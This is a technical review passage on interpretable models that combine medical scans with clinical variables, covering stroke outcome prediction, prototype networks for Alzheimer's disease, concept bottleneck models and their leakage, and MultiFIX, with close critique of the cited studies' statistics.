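### From readable to flexible

*Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes* (Kook, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) builds these models from intercepts and shifts. Intercepts are the cut points, which are either the same for every patient (a simple intercept) or computed by a network from the patient's data (a complex intercept). A shift moves all the cut points together and is either a coefficient times a variable (a linear shift) or the single output of a network (a complex shift).

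| Model | h(y \| B, x) | What still reads as a log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables only | θ(y) − x⊤β | Every coefficient |
| Scan as a complex shift | θ(y) − η(B) − x⊤β | Every coefficient, for a given scan, and the difference between two scan scores |
| Curves for the clinical variables | θ(y) − η(B) − Σβ_j(x_j) | The difference between two points on a curve, and between two scan scores |
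| One network for all clinical variables | θ(y) − η(B) − β(x) | Differences in the scan score and in the joint clinical score, but nothing for a single variable |
| Scan as a complex intercept | θ(y, B) − x⊤β | Every clinical coefficient; the scan has a separate effect at each threshold |
| Everything in the intercept | θ(y, B, x) | Nothing |

The last model is an ordinary multi-class network written in a different way, and its inputs can interact freely. The complex intercept for the scan is a more interesting compromise. It replaces the single scan score with six numbers, so a large lesion can raise the odds of death more than the odds of mild symptoms. The network produces the first cut point and the gaps between successive cut points, and an exponential function keeps the gaps positive so that the cut points stay in order. A display for doctors then needs to show six scan contributions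 per patient, or only the one for the threshold that matters.

A yes/no outcome has only one threshold, so a complex intercept and a complex shift are the same model. Brändli and colleagues call the image part of their binary-outcome model a complex intercept, but it is a single additive score.

The Zurich group prefers the simpler version unless the more flexible one predicts substantially better, which it rarely did in the group's data. Image-only models with a complex intercept performed comparably to those with a complex shift. A curve for age was flat up to about 75 and then rose, but a straight line also fit within the confidence band.

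### Training and averaging the networks

The clinical coefficients should be close to their final values before the image network starts to learn. In the 2022 study, the group copied them from a fitted clinical-only regression, then trained everything together at a low learning rate. In *Outcome prediction and individualized treatment effect estimation*, Herzog, Bühler and colleagues (2025) started the same way with CT scans and report that performance dropped significantly when they trained both parts together from the start. This is probably because a large network can memorise the outcomes of a few hundred patients before the coefficients have settled, which leaves little for the clinical variables to explain.

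For the 407 patients, the Zurich group trained five copies of each image model and averaged them, as is usual for neural additive models. Kook, Götschi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Interpretable Ensembles*, average the entire log-odds formula:

$$\bar h = \sum_m w_m h_m = \bar\theta(y) - \bar\eta(B) - x^\top\bar\beta$$

The weights w_m sum to 1. The ensemble has the same form as its members, with one averaged coefficient per clinical variable and one averaged score per scan. It averages the image networks' outputs, not their internal weights.

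Averaging the models' probabilities instead would mean that the combined log-odds were no longer a sum of separate contributions. For example, diabetes might add 1.0 to the log-odds in each of two models that score one patient's scan very differently. Without diabetes, the patient's total log-odds are −1.5 and +0.5, or probabilities of 0.18 and 0.62. With diabetes, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.82. The average probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, an increase of only 0.79 in log-odds. For a patient whose scan gets the same score from both models, the increase would be the full 1.0. Averaging probabilities therefore makes the effect of diabetes depend on the scan, an interaction that neither model contains.

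Log-loss is a convex function of the log-odds, so for every patient the additive ensemble's log-loss is no higher than the weighted average of its members', though it can be higher than the best member's. Kook and colleagues tested whether keeping the ensemble additive reduces accuracy, using skin photographs and ages from 33,058 patients, 1.8% of whom had a malignant lesion. Additive ensembles and two conventional kinds performed about equally well. Choosing the weights on held-out patients improved the results further, but equal weights are a safer default when the held-out set has few events.

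It also helps to show the five scores next to their average, because a scan contribution of +0.9 is less trustworthy if the individual networks' scores range from −0.2 to +2.0 than if they all lie near 0.9.

### What scans have added in stroke

The Zurich cohort consists of 295 patients with ischaemic stroke and 112 with a transient ischaemic attack, whose symptoms pass without permanent damage. All had diffusion-weighted MRI, which shows fresh strokes as bright areas. The clinical variables include age, sex, risk factors, disability before the stroke, and the NIHSS, a bedside score of stroke severity. Brändli and colleagues compared the inputs in a ten-fold cross-validation:

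| Inputs | AUC | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.478 |
| Scan | 0.714 | 0.452 |
| Clinical variables | 0.809 | 0.368 |
| Both | 0.812 | 0.384 |

Adding the scan to the clinical variables raised the AUC by 0.003 and made the log-loss worse by 0.016. Both can happen because a slightly better ranking can come with a few confidently wrong probabilities, which an overfitted scan score would produce. The confidence intervals for log-loss are wide (0.308 to 0.433 without the scan, 0.306 to 0.470 with it), so this isn't good evidence that the scan makes the predictions worse. But these figures don't justify adding the image network.

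To test whether a shortage of patients explained this result, the 2022 study refitted the clinical and combined models on smaller samples, with 30 random splits at each of seven sizes. Both models improved as the sample grew, but the difference between them stayed around zero. This doesn't show what would happen with 5,000 patients, because subsamples drawn from 407 patients can't reveal a trend that starts only in larger samples.

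One clue to why the scan adds so little is that the frontal lobe, which shrinks with age, dropped out of the explanation maps once age entered the model. Two different methods gave similar maps: Grad-CAM, and occlusion, which covers one block of the scan at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. The idea that the network had been estimating age from the scan remains a hypothesis based on averaged pictures. A more direct check would be to compute the correlation between η(B) and age in both models. If they are right, part of the image-only AUC of 0.714 reflects something that was already in the patient's record, and an image-only AUC is a poor guide to what a scan will add. (The formal remedies for shared information of this kind are a separate subject.)

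The group's best result for scans comes from a narrower set of patients. *Deep Learning Versus Neurologists* (Herzog, Kook and colleagues, 2023) covers 222 people with a blockage in the same segment of the middle cerebral artery, all treated by mechanical thrombectomy (removing the clot through a catheter). Clinical variables plus diffusion MRI gave the highest AUC in cross-validation, 0.766, and adding perfusion MRI did not improve it. The group then compared the models with five experienced stroke neurologists on 50 test patients.

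| Information provided | Model accuracy | Neurologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 60% | 60% |
| Clinical data and scans | 72% | 64% |

The scans helped the model more than they helped the neurologists. However, 72% of 50 patients is 36 people, six more than with clinical data alone. The reported interval of 67.8% to 76% is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty in a sample of 50. A standard binomial interval for 36 out of 50 runs from about 58% to 83%.

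The 2025 models by Herzog and colleagues use data from MR CLEAN, a Dutch randomised trial of thrombectomy for blockages of large brain arteries. Clinical variables alone gave an AUC of 0.719 in 449 patients. Adding CT angiography, which shows the blood vessels, gave 0.737, and plain CT gave 0.717. The gain from angiography was not significant, and it depended on the pre-trained image network. With the second network they tried, the AUC was 0.716 and the log-loss was slightly worse than without any scan.

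These models also estimate how much each patient would benefit from thrombectomy. Treatment is one more term in the sum, so it multiplies every patient's odds of a favourable outcome by the same amount. With the trial's odds ratio of 2.09, a patient with a 5% chance of a favourable outcome without thrombectomy would have a 10% chance with it, and a patient with a 40% chance would have 58%. The estimated benefit therefore varies only with the patient's chance of a favourable outcome without thrombectomy. The model can't find patients in whom the treatment works unusually well, and it ranked patients by benefit little better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (2026) instead fits causal models to observational data from several centres, and reports that the estimated effects correctly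 rank the MR CLEAN patients by their observed frequency of good outcomes.

*Integrating cross-sectional imaging data into functional outcome prediction models* (Te Nijenhuis, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2026) studied far more patients: 2,927 from 17 Dutch centres, all selected for thrombectomy. Its combined models are fusion models, which join up to 64 image features to nine clinical ones, so the scans could contribute more than they could through a single score. Adding them still did not improve prediction. On 292 held-out patients, a network using tabular data had an AUC of 0.84, as did plain logistic regression, while the two combined models had 0.83 (p = 0.16 and 0.67 against the tabular network). In validation, the combined models stopped improving after roughly 770 to 1,000 training patients, so a shortage of data is a less convincing explanation here than in Zurich.

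But the tabular data in that comparison included three variables that a radiologist reads from the scans: the site of the blockage, the blood supply through side vessels, and the extent of early damage. Without them, the test AUC of logistic regression was 0.73, and the tabular network's was 0.79. So the scans did contain useful information, but the radiologists' readings had already captured it. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues suggest that a network could do this reading instead. Their results support this only weakly, since one of their image networks had an AUC of 0.75 when combined with the purely clinical variables, below the 0.79 for those variables alone.

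The results of the earlier studies they review are more mixed. Two studies using diffusion MRI, each with more than 4,000 patients, reported higher AUCs with scans than without. In one, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.77. Another study, using CT angiography in 3,279 patients, reported an AUC of 0.81 with scans and 0.80 without. A plausible explanation is that diffusion MRI shows damaged tissue that early CT often misses, and that models need data from thousands of patients to learn from it. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no publication has convincingly improved on tabular models. They also point out that disability at 90 days depends on the procedure and what happens afterwards, which a scan taken on admission can't show.

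### Scores trained in a separate stage

The image network can also be trained on its own to predict the outcome. Its log-odds s then enter a logistic regression as one more variable:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \alpha s + x^\top\beta$$

The result is just as additive, and the second stage needs only standard software and a few coefficients. An explainable boosting machine can take s in the same way. But the network is trained without the clinical variables, so it is likely to learn to estimate age from the scan. The coefficient α scales the whole score, so it can't remove only the part that duplicates age.

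*BC-SMART* (Tang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast cancer. One network scores the MRI scan, another scores digitised slides of the biopsy, and a logistic regression combines the two scores with clinical variables. In 705 women from four institutions, the AUC was 0.903 in internal testing and 0.901 in external testing, higher than for the clinical, MRI-only or pathology-only models. The paper uses Shapley values to show how much each source contributes, although a logistic regression already gives the contributions exactly.

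The difference from stroke probably comes more from the disease than from the two-stage design. A biopsy slide shows the tumour that the drugs have to kill, while the bedside severity score already reflects much of what a stroke scan shows. The two-stage design has also worked in stroke. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues describe a model that Jo and colleagues fitted to data from 4,147 patients, which combined a single image probability with clinical variables. Its AUC of 0.78 was significantly higher than the AUC from images or clinical variables alone.

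An AUC of 0.90 is also unusually high for this breast cancer outcome. Geras (2026), in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*, reports 0.79 in 1,412 patients from nine external cohorts. That model also has two stages, but the first estimates gene activity from the biopsy slide and the second predicts the response from those estimates and clinical variables. The patients and inputs differ, so comparing the two AUCs can't show which method is better. Still, the gap suggests waiting for results from more hospitals before expecting 0.90 elsewhere.

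#### Why the network must not have seen the patient

Fitting the second stage to scores for the same patients used to train the image network puts too much weight on the scan and too little on everything else, and makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. Suppose the network has memorised every outcome and gives +5 to each training patient who had the event and −5 to everyone else. The score then predicts perfectly in these patients, so the regression makes α very large and leaves the clinical variables with almost no influence. For new patients the score may be worthless, and the model barely uses the clinical variables that would have worked. Real networks memorise only partly, but the error is in the same direction.

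The remedy is to produce the scores by cross-validation:

1. Divide the training patients into five groups, keeping all scans of one patient in the same group.
2. Train the image network on four groups and score the fifth. Repeat until every patient has a score from a network that never saw them.
3. Fit the logistic regression to these scores and the clinical variables.
4. For new patients, use the average log-odds of the five networks, or one network retrained on all the training patients.

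Early stopping and the choice of network settings must also use only the four groups' data, because the fifth group is no longer truly held out if its results help select the network. Averaging in step 4 can make the scores less spread out than those used in step 3, so the calibration slope needs checking on separate patients.

Joint training carries a similar risk, since the image network can overfit the training patients' outcomes while the clinical coefficients are still adjusting. Stopping training when the log-loss on held-out patients is lowest limits this overfitting.

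### Testing whether the scan adds anything

To test whether a scan adds information, a study should compare the best clinical model with the same model plus the scan, on patients not used to develop either model. The clinical model should include curves where they help and any radiologist's readings that would be available when the decision is made. Leaving those readings out tests whether the network can replace them. Both questions are legitimate, but a paper should state which one it addresses.

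A paired comparison subtracts the clinical model's log-loss from the combined model's for each test patient, then averages the differences. A negative average means that adding the scan improved the predictions. Resampling the patients many times gives a confidence interval for the average difference. This method is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, which is how Herzog and colleagues judged the gain from CT angiography. Both models have larger errors on the same patients, and much of this shared variation cancels in the subtraction. The 2022 Zurich study did subtract the clinical model's result within each split, and still found no significant improvement.

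In a small dataset, a single split into training and test patients is not enough to measure a model's performance reliably. Herzog and colleagues mention an earlier study that reported an AUC of 0.85 from one such split. They saw a value that high in one of their own five splits, but not across all test patients.

A negative result should also come with some evidence that the network could learn anything from the scans. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues trained their two image networks to predict the patient's sex and obtained AUCs of 0.73 and 0.75, so the pipeline was not completely broken, but it may still have been mediocre.

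### When the scan is missing

Scans are missing or unusable more often than published results suggest, because studies usually exclude the affected patients. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues excluded 650 of 3,577 patients (18%) because of too few slices, artefacts, failed alignment and similar problems with their scans. Herzog and colleagues excluded 51 of 500. A hospital using such a model will still need predictions for these patients.

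If contributions are centred, deleting a missing scan's term and adding up the rest assumes that the patient has an average scan, which is often wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose each standard deviation of age adds 0.3 to the log-odds in the combined model, and the scan's contribution rises by 0.4 on average over the same interval because older brains look worse. A patient of average age with an average scan has a total of −1.5. For someone two standard deviations older, deleting the scan term gives −1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9, a probability of 0.29. A typical scan at that age would have added another 0.8, for a total of −0.1 and a probability of 0.48.

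A regression refitted without scans gets close to the second figure, because its age coefficient rises to nearly 0.7. (It stays slightly below 0.7 because scans differ among people of the same age, and averaging over those differences pulls the probabilities towards one half.)

The two approaches differ more in practice when the scan score shares more information with the clinical variables. In the 2022 Zurich study, adding the scan changed the clinical coefficients only slightly, so deleting its term would probably have done little harm. Deleting the term should do more harm when the score comes from a separate first stage, because that network has had to learn about age from the scan. Comparing the clinical coefficients with and without the scan shows which case applies.

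The safest arrangement is to keep two models, the combined one and a clinical-only regression fitted to every patient, including those without a usable scan. When the software switches between them, it should say which model is in use and show that model's contributions. Adding a "scan missing" constant to the combined model, as is done for missing laboratory values, corrects the average prediction but leaves the age coefficient at 0.3. Predicting the scan score from the clinical variables and inserting the estimate recovers most of the lost information. The display should then attribute the estimate to age and the other variables that produced it, because labelling it "scan" would imply that the patient had a usable scan.

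A hospital should test whichever method it chooses on patients whose scans were actually missing or unusable. These patients may have been too restless to lie still or too ill to wait, so a fallback model that works for patients with good scans may not be calibrated for them.

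## Making the image term itself inspectable

A single score doesn't show what in the scan produced it, and heat maps such as the Grad-CAM maps of the stroke models show only which regions influenced it. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* gives the example of a map that highlights the edge of a lung nodule. The map looks the same whether the network responded to spikes, lobes, an irregular margin or the texture. Several designs try to make this clearer by building the image term from parts that a person can examine.

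### PANIC: similarity to stored scans

PANIC, the Alzheimer's model by Wolf and colleagues, replaces the single score with similarities to prototypes. It sorts people into three groups: cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment, and dementia. The scans are FDG-PET, which shows how much glucose each part of the brain is using. Each group c has its own total:

$$\mu^c = \beta_0^c + \sum_n f_n^c(x_n) + \sum_{k=1}^{2} g_k^c(\text{scan})$$

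A softmax turns the three totals into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The log-odds of dementia against normal are the difference between those two totals, and an input's contribution to the log-odds is the difference between its terms in them. A chart of the dementia total alone can mislead, because a variable that adds 0.5 to all three totals doesn't change the probabilities.

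The model computes the image terms g as follows:

1. A 3D convolutional network turns the scan into a coarse grid with 256 numbers at each position.
2. A small module reduces these to 64 features per position.
3. Another module produces six attention masks, two for each group. A mask gives every grid position a weight between 0 and 1.
4. For each mask, the model multiplies the features by the weights and averages over the grid. This gives 64 numbers that summarise what the mask selected.
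5. The model compares these with the 64 numbers of the matching prototype by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
6. It adds the two similarities for each group to that group's total.

The features are always positive, so once the prototypes come from real scans, every similarity lies between 0 and 1. With two unweighted similarities per group, the scan can favour one group over another by at most 2 in log-odds, a factor of 7.4 in the odds. The clinical terms have no such cap. Wolf and colleagues calculate that recording a 71-year-old's age as 30 would change the age term in the dementia total from −0.138 to 3.28, more than the two dementia prototypes can contribute together. The error would be obvious in the patient's list of contributions, though.

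Prototypes start as trainable vectors that don't correspond to any real scan. At intervals, the training procedure replaces each one with the closest vector from a training scan of the same group. The researchers evaluate the model only straight after a replacement, because otherwise they would have no scan to show the doctor. In ProtoPNet, the 2019 network that introduced this kind of prototype, each prototype is a single small patch of a training image, whereas a PANIC mask can cover several separate regions, such as the hippocampus on both sides of the brain.

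The training loss has six terms:

| Term | Weight | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 1 | Accurate probabilities for the three groups |
| Output penalty | 0.01 | Small clinical contributions |
| Cluster | 0.5 | High similarity to the nearest prototype of the person's own group |
| Separation | 0.5 | Low similarity to the nearest prototype of any other group |
| Occurrence | 0.5 | Small masks |
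| Affine | 0.5 | Masks that turn and stretch with the scan |

#### What the test showed

Wolf and colleagues tested PANIC on 1,245 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative: 379 normal, 610 with mild impairment and 256 with dementia. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the proportions classified correctly in each group. Guessing would give 33%. Over five folds, PANIC reached 60.7% (SD 4.4), and DAFT, a fusion model from the same research group, reached 56.2% (SD 4.5).

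If the folds were independent, the difference of 4.5 points would have a standard error of about 2.8 and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +11. The folds share most of their training data, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Comparing the models fold by fold might have reduced it, but the paper gives only the two averages. PANIC is therefore unlikely to be much worse than DAFT, but it is unclear whether it is better.

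The PANIC paper concludes that interpretability "does not necessitate a loss in prediction performance". That is fair for this one comparator, which was tuned over 100 random configurations, but a stronger fusion model might still have beaten PANIC. The paper also doesn't report a version without the scan, so we can't tell whether the prototypes improve the predictions. The scan's first place in the ranking of inputs by average absolute contribution doesn't show that they do, because similarities are never negative and the ranking doesn't centre them. A prototype with a similarity of 0.8 to every patient would look important without helping to distinguish between patients.

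### PIMPNet: prototypes for age

De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification*, use prototypes for age as well as for images. The network scores how clearly each image prototype is present in an MRI scan, from 0 to 1. It also learns five typical ages, each with a window of about four years on either side. To make a prediction, it adds up points for each diagnosis, and each prototype that is present contributes to one or both.

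Adding age didn't help in 550 people, 243 of them with Alzheimer's disease. Balanced accuracy was 83% with or without it (SD 4 for both). With a different image network, adding age raised accuracy from 66% (SD 9) to 70% (SD 4), a small gain relative to the spread. This is probably partly because the patients and healthy controls had nearly the same mean age, 75 and 76, so age alone could hardly separate them. Age matters mostly for interpreting shrinkage, since shrinkage that is normal at 88 can be alarming at 60, and a scoring sheet can't represent that interaction. De Santi and colleagues suspect the same and plan to try a different interpretable classifier.

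The more accurate model also had 143 prototypes on average, 74 of them present in a typical scan, which is too many for a doctor to check. The other had only 10, with four in a typical scan, but was much less accurate. In both models, most of the prototype volume was background according to a brain atlas (59% in the more accurate model and 77% in the other).

### Are the highlighted regions what the network used?

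A prototype explanation implies that the scan resembles the stored example and that the resemblance is in the highlighted region. Either claim can be false even when the similarity score's contribution to the model's sum is known exactly.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image regions resemble the prototypes they are matched to, using ProtoPNets trained to recognise 200 bird species. They started with photographs in which the network had correctly matched, for example, a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then changed some pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little to see. The network now matched the bird's stomach to the head prototype, with an even higher similarity. It still named the right species, so monitoring its accuracy would not have revealed the error.

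Their other experiment is more relevant to hospitals, where such attacks are unlikely, because it involved no attacker. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of half the species before training. When the trained network then saw an uncompressed version of a photograph from one of these species, its similarity to the prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look alike. The network had partly been matching compression artefacts, which people can't see in a picture of the prototype. The medical equivalent would be a hospital with sicker patients and a scanner that leaves its own noise pattern. A doctor looking at a PET scan couldn't spot a false match as easily as one between a stomach and a head. Adversarial training and data augmentation made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

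A more basic problem is that the highlighted regions may not be the ones that affected the output. ProtoPNet draws its heat map by enlarging the network's coarse similarity grid to the size of the image, which assumes that each grid position describes the part of the image underneath it. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include all three of PANIC's, gives a counterexample with two convolutional layers. The top-left pixel of a 3 × 3 image activates the bottom-right corner of the output, so the enlarged map highlights the bottom right of the image, although the pixels there had no effect. In the deep networks used in practice, every grid position can receive information from the whole image.

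The same paper shows that this can fail badly on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Nearly all the regions that were supposed to show the prototypes were in the image background. Deleting the most highlighted pixels from a prototype's own source image changed the image's distance from the prototype by only 0.001 on average, whereas deleting the pixels with the largest Shapley values changed it by 8.8. This test somewhat favours Shapley values, which are themselves based on removing pixels, but a change of 0.001 means the original maps were almost useless.

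The proposed repair, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values to divide each similarity score among the pixels. Its maps match the model's calculation, but they spread over much of the image, and the X-ray prototypes turned out to encode general anatomy such as the heart and spine. The appealing explanation that one small patch looks like another therefore no longer holds. ProtoPFaith is also a post-hoc method, which removes part of the reason for using prototypes.

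PANIC has the same weakness. Its similarities add up exactly, but its pictures come from enlarging the masks and keeping everything above 30% of the maximum. The affine loss makes a mask turn with the scan, but it doesn't stop information from elsewhere in the brain from reaching the positions the mask selects. When PANIC shows a patient's similarity to a dementia prototype as 0.44, that number is part of the prediction, but the coloured region next to it is only a rough guide to where the similarity comes from. A builder can check the region by blanking it out and recomputing the similarity, then blanking out everything else instead.

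Later work addresses this problem in two ways. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation to restrict each explanation to a region that is already meaningful. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) looks for a set of the network's internal features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, but someone still has to work out what the features in that set depict.

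### Concept bottlenecks: named findings

A concept bottleneck model first estimates the probability of each of a list of named findings, then predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. If the second stage is a weighted sum, the image term becomes

$$g(\text{image}) = \sum_k w_k\,\hat c_k(\text{image})$$

where ĉ_k is the estimated probability of finding k. The scan's single line in the patient's table splits into several, such as "enlarged heart +0.7" and "fluid around the lungs +0.2". A doctor who disagrees about the heart can correct that finding and see the prediction change. The main practical obstacle is that somebody has to label the findings in thousands of images.

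Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, avoid this by taking the labels from written reports. They used a radiologist's phrase lists to label the reports of 40,083 chest X-rays for 11 findings and six outcomes (five diseases and "no relevant finding"). One network predicts the findings, and they compared three ways of deriving a diagnosis from them.

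| Second stage | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR, links set by a radiologist | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Noisy-OR, links learned from the data | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| None (the network predicts the diagnosis directly) | 0.683 | 0.038 |

A noisy-OR model calculates the probability of each finding from the diseases a patient has. If pneumonia causes visible opacities in 60% of patients and heart failure does in 50%, someone with both has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of showing none, and so an 80% chance of showing some. The full model adds a small probability for findings that no listed disease explains. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each disease from the findings. This is readable but not additive, because opacities count for less as evidence of pneumonia once heart failure accounts for them. A logistic second stage would keep the contributions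 separate, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The three bottlenecks share the same predicted findings, so the comparison among them is fair, and the radiologist's knowledge seems to have helped. The gap of 0.114 between the best bottleneck and the direct network is much less convincing. The direct network's AUC of 0.683 is low for a chest X-ray classifier, which suggests a weak baseline. The findings and diagnoses also come from the same sentences in the reports, so the bottleneck had extra training labels closely tied to the diagnoses.

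In a better-matched test from colonoscopy, *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* trained a bottleneck and a black-box network under identical conditions to sort polyps into three types. The bottleneck's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the proportion of positive predictions that are correct, was 95.20%, compared with 94.97% for the black box. The paired difference was +0.23 points (95% interval −2.62 to 3.08), so the data are compatible with the bottleneck losing 2.5 points but not 5.

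Other comparisons are less favourable. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (2025) reports that black-box models consistently beat bottlenecks built on earlier medical foundation models, though its own bottleneck matched or beat the black-box models in most settings. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* pools many studies and finds that interpretable models in radiology have an AUC 0.063 lower on average. It suggests this gap may be a fundamental limit. The polyp result is evidence against such a limit, and a pooled average mixes good designs with poor ones.

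#### Leakage

The score for a finding in a bottleneck can carry information about something other than that finding. Suppose two patients both have an enlarged heart, and the network gives them scores of 0.91 and 0.97 for it. If the difference reflects a pacemaker visible on the X-ray, and the weight on this score is 10, the second patient gets an extra 0.6 in log-odds, which appears in the table as an effect of heart size.

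*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, the score for a finding contains more information about the outcome than the true finding does. In inter-concept leakage, the score contains more information about other findings than the true label does. Continuous scores make both possible because their decimal digits can carry extra information. Training the whole model together encourages leakage because it rewards anything that lowers the final loss. A short list of findings makes leakage worse because it leaves out more of the information that is useful for prediction.

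*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that predicted findings can be accurate and still carry extra information about the outcome. To test for this, it ranks the findings by their correlation with the outcome and trains two simple classifiers on the few least correlated, one using the true findings and the other the predicted ones. If the classifier using predicted findings does better, those predictions must contain information that the true findings don't.

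*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. One shuffles the concepts to make them meaningless, after which accuracy should fall to chance. The other replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, which should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. If it falls instead, the model was using information that the true concepts don't contain. In experiments on ordinary photographs, the paper's own model passed, but a "label-free" bottleneck, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly.

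The replacement test matters most for a clinical model because it simulates a doctor correcting a finding. In a leaky model, replacing a wrong finding with the right one can make the prediction worse.

Rounding each finding to yes or no removes most of the hidden information, but it also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as the difference between a possible fracture and a definite one. A builder can instead train the second stage on the true findings, so that it never learns to use the extra digits in the predicted ones. A builder can also add a separate image score for everything the findings miss and show it as "other image information". If that score is usually the largest, the list of findings is inadequate.

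A simpler problem with clinical data is that a finding can be almost the same as the diagnosis. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, in 1,953 intensive-care patients, using records and notes rather than images. They warn that a concept such as a low ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen is part of how doctors define ARDS, so it can stand in for the label.

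To reduce this risk, they had a language model extract further concepts from the clinical notes. They report that this improved performance by 8 to 10%. They argue that the notes are independent of the labels, but an expert assigned those labels by reading notes, radiology reports and echocardiograms from the same records. One of the extracted concepts was the overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, so some of the gain may come from diagnoses already stated in the notes.

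### MultiFIX: a few features and a formula

*MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) combines features learned from images and clinical data using a formula short enough to read. The method starts with an ordinary fusion design, in which one network processes the image, another processes the clinical variables, and a third combines their outputs. Each of the first two networks outputs very few features, at most three in later versions. Genetic programming then replaces the clinical and combining networks with formulas. It generates many small expressions, keeps those that best reproduce the network's output, and recombines them over hundreds of generations. The image network remains in the final model, and Grad-CAM maps are the only explanation of it.

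The result isn't necessarily additive, since the formula may contain "and", "or" and "if", but any interaction is written out. *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the method finds the right formula, using made-up problems with known answers. Each of 1,000 artificial images contains some combination of a circle, a rectangle and a triangle, and comes with ten random numbers. The table gives balanced accuracies.

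| Rule for the outcome | Image only | Numbers only | Best combined network | Change with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle and x₁ > x₂ | 0.607 | 0.693 | 0.939 | under 0.01 |
| Circle or x₁ > x₂, but not both (XOR) | 0.502 | 0.552 | 0.918 | +0.035 |
| Two shapes and two comparisons | 0.655 | 0.674 | 0.799 | +0.020 |
| Four classes, from circle and x₁ > x₂ | 0.485 | 0.453 | 0.919 | +0.075 |

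In the XOR problem, neither source predicts the outcome on its own, so an additive model fitted to it would give everyone a probability of about one half. MultiFIX solved the problem and performed just as well after switching to formulas. But the rules behind these data were short formulas made of operations available to the search, which is unlikely to be true of medical outcomes.

The 2024 paper reports cases where training fails. On its version of XOR, the network scored only 0.495 when all parts were trained together from scratch. It learned the task (0.965) only after the researchers first trained the image part to reconstruct images, then froze it for a while so that the other part could catch up. On a three-way version, with two shapes and one clinical-style feature, the network failed even with these steps. Identical shapes appear with both outcomes, so the image network receives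 contradictory corrections until the other network has learned its feature, and the other network has the same problem in reverse. The researchers doubt that real medical data often behave like this.

Their real-data example was melanoma, with 1,000 skin photographs plus age, sex and the location of the lesion. Images alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.806 and clinical variables alone 0.627. The best of five combined networks reached 0.812, a gain over images alone that was well within the variation between folds. The final formula contained no clinical variables and essentially returned one image feature. The formula was short, so this useful negative result was easy to see.

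Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multimodal Explainable AI Models from Medical Images and Tabular Data*, return to the same skin data and report that MultiFIX outperforms models with a single source. Because the clinical variables had added so little, they built a new outcome with four levels, calculated as twice the original diagnosis plus one if the patient is over 60. Age helps predict this outcome because they included it in the definition. The search recovered the rule "age < 63", and the formulas scored 0.837 against 0.838 for the network they replaced. (The printed formula, 2I + T − 1, seems to have its signs reversed. With T = 1 for patients under 63, the outcome would be 2I + 1 − T.) The test shows that the pipeline can recover a known rule, in this case a plain sum.

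MultiFIX explains how the image feature is used more clearly than it explains what the feature represents. In the problem with two shapes, the network spread both shapes across two features instead of giving each shape its own, and the researchers had to plot many images to work out the encoding.

### Measured image features as ordinary variables

A model can use measurements from a scan instead of an image network. Software or a radiologist takes the measurement, which enters the model like a laboratory value, with its own shape function. PANIC uses such measurements alongside its prototypes. Four of its clinical variables come from MRI: the volumes of the left and right hippocampus and the thickness of the left and right entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that Alzheimer's disease also affects early. In the one patient whose contributions the paper shows in full, hippocampal volume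 mattered most. The total influence of imaging in PANIC therefore includes these variables as well as the PET term.

A volume in millilitres has a meaning outside the model, so doctors can compare it with normal values, measure it again, and see whether its curve makes sense. For example, PANIC's curve for mild impairment appears to overfit a few people with a very small right hippocampus. This is visible on the plot but would have been hidden inside an image network. Measurements also work with any model in this reference, including logistic regression and explainable boosting machines, and need far fewer patients than an image network does. In the Dutch stroke data, the radiologists' readings already contained the information the image networks could add.

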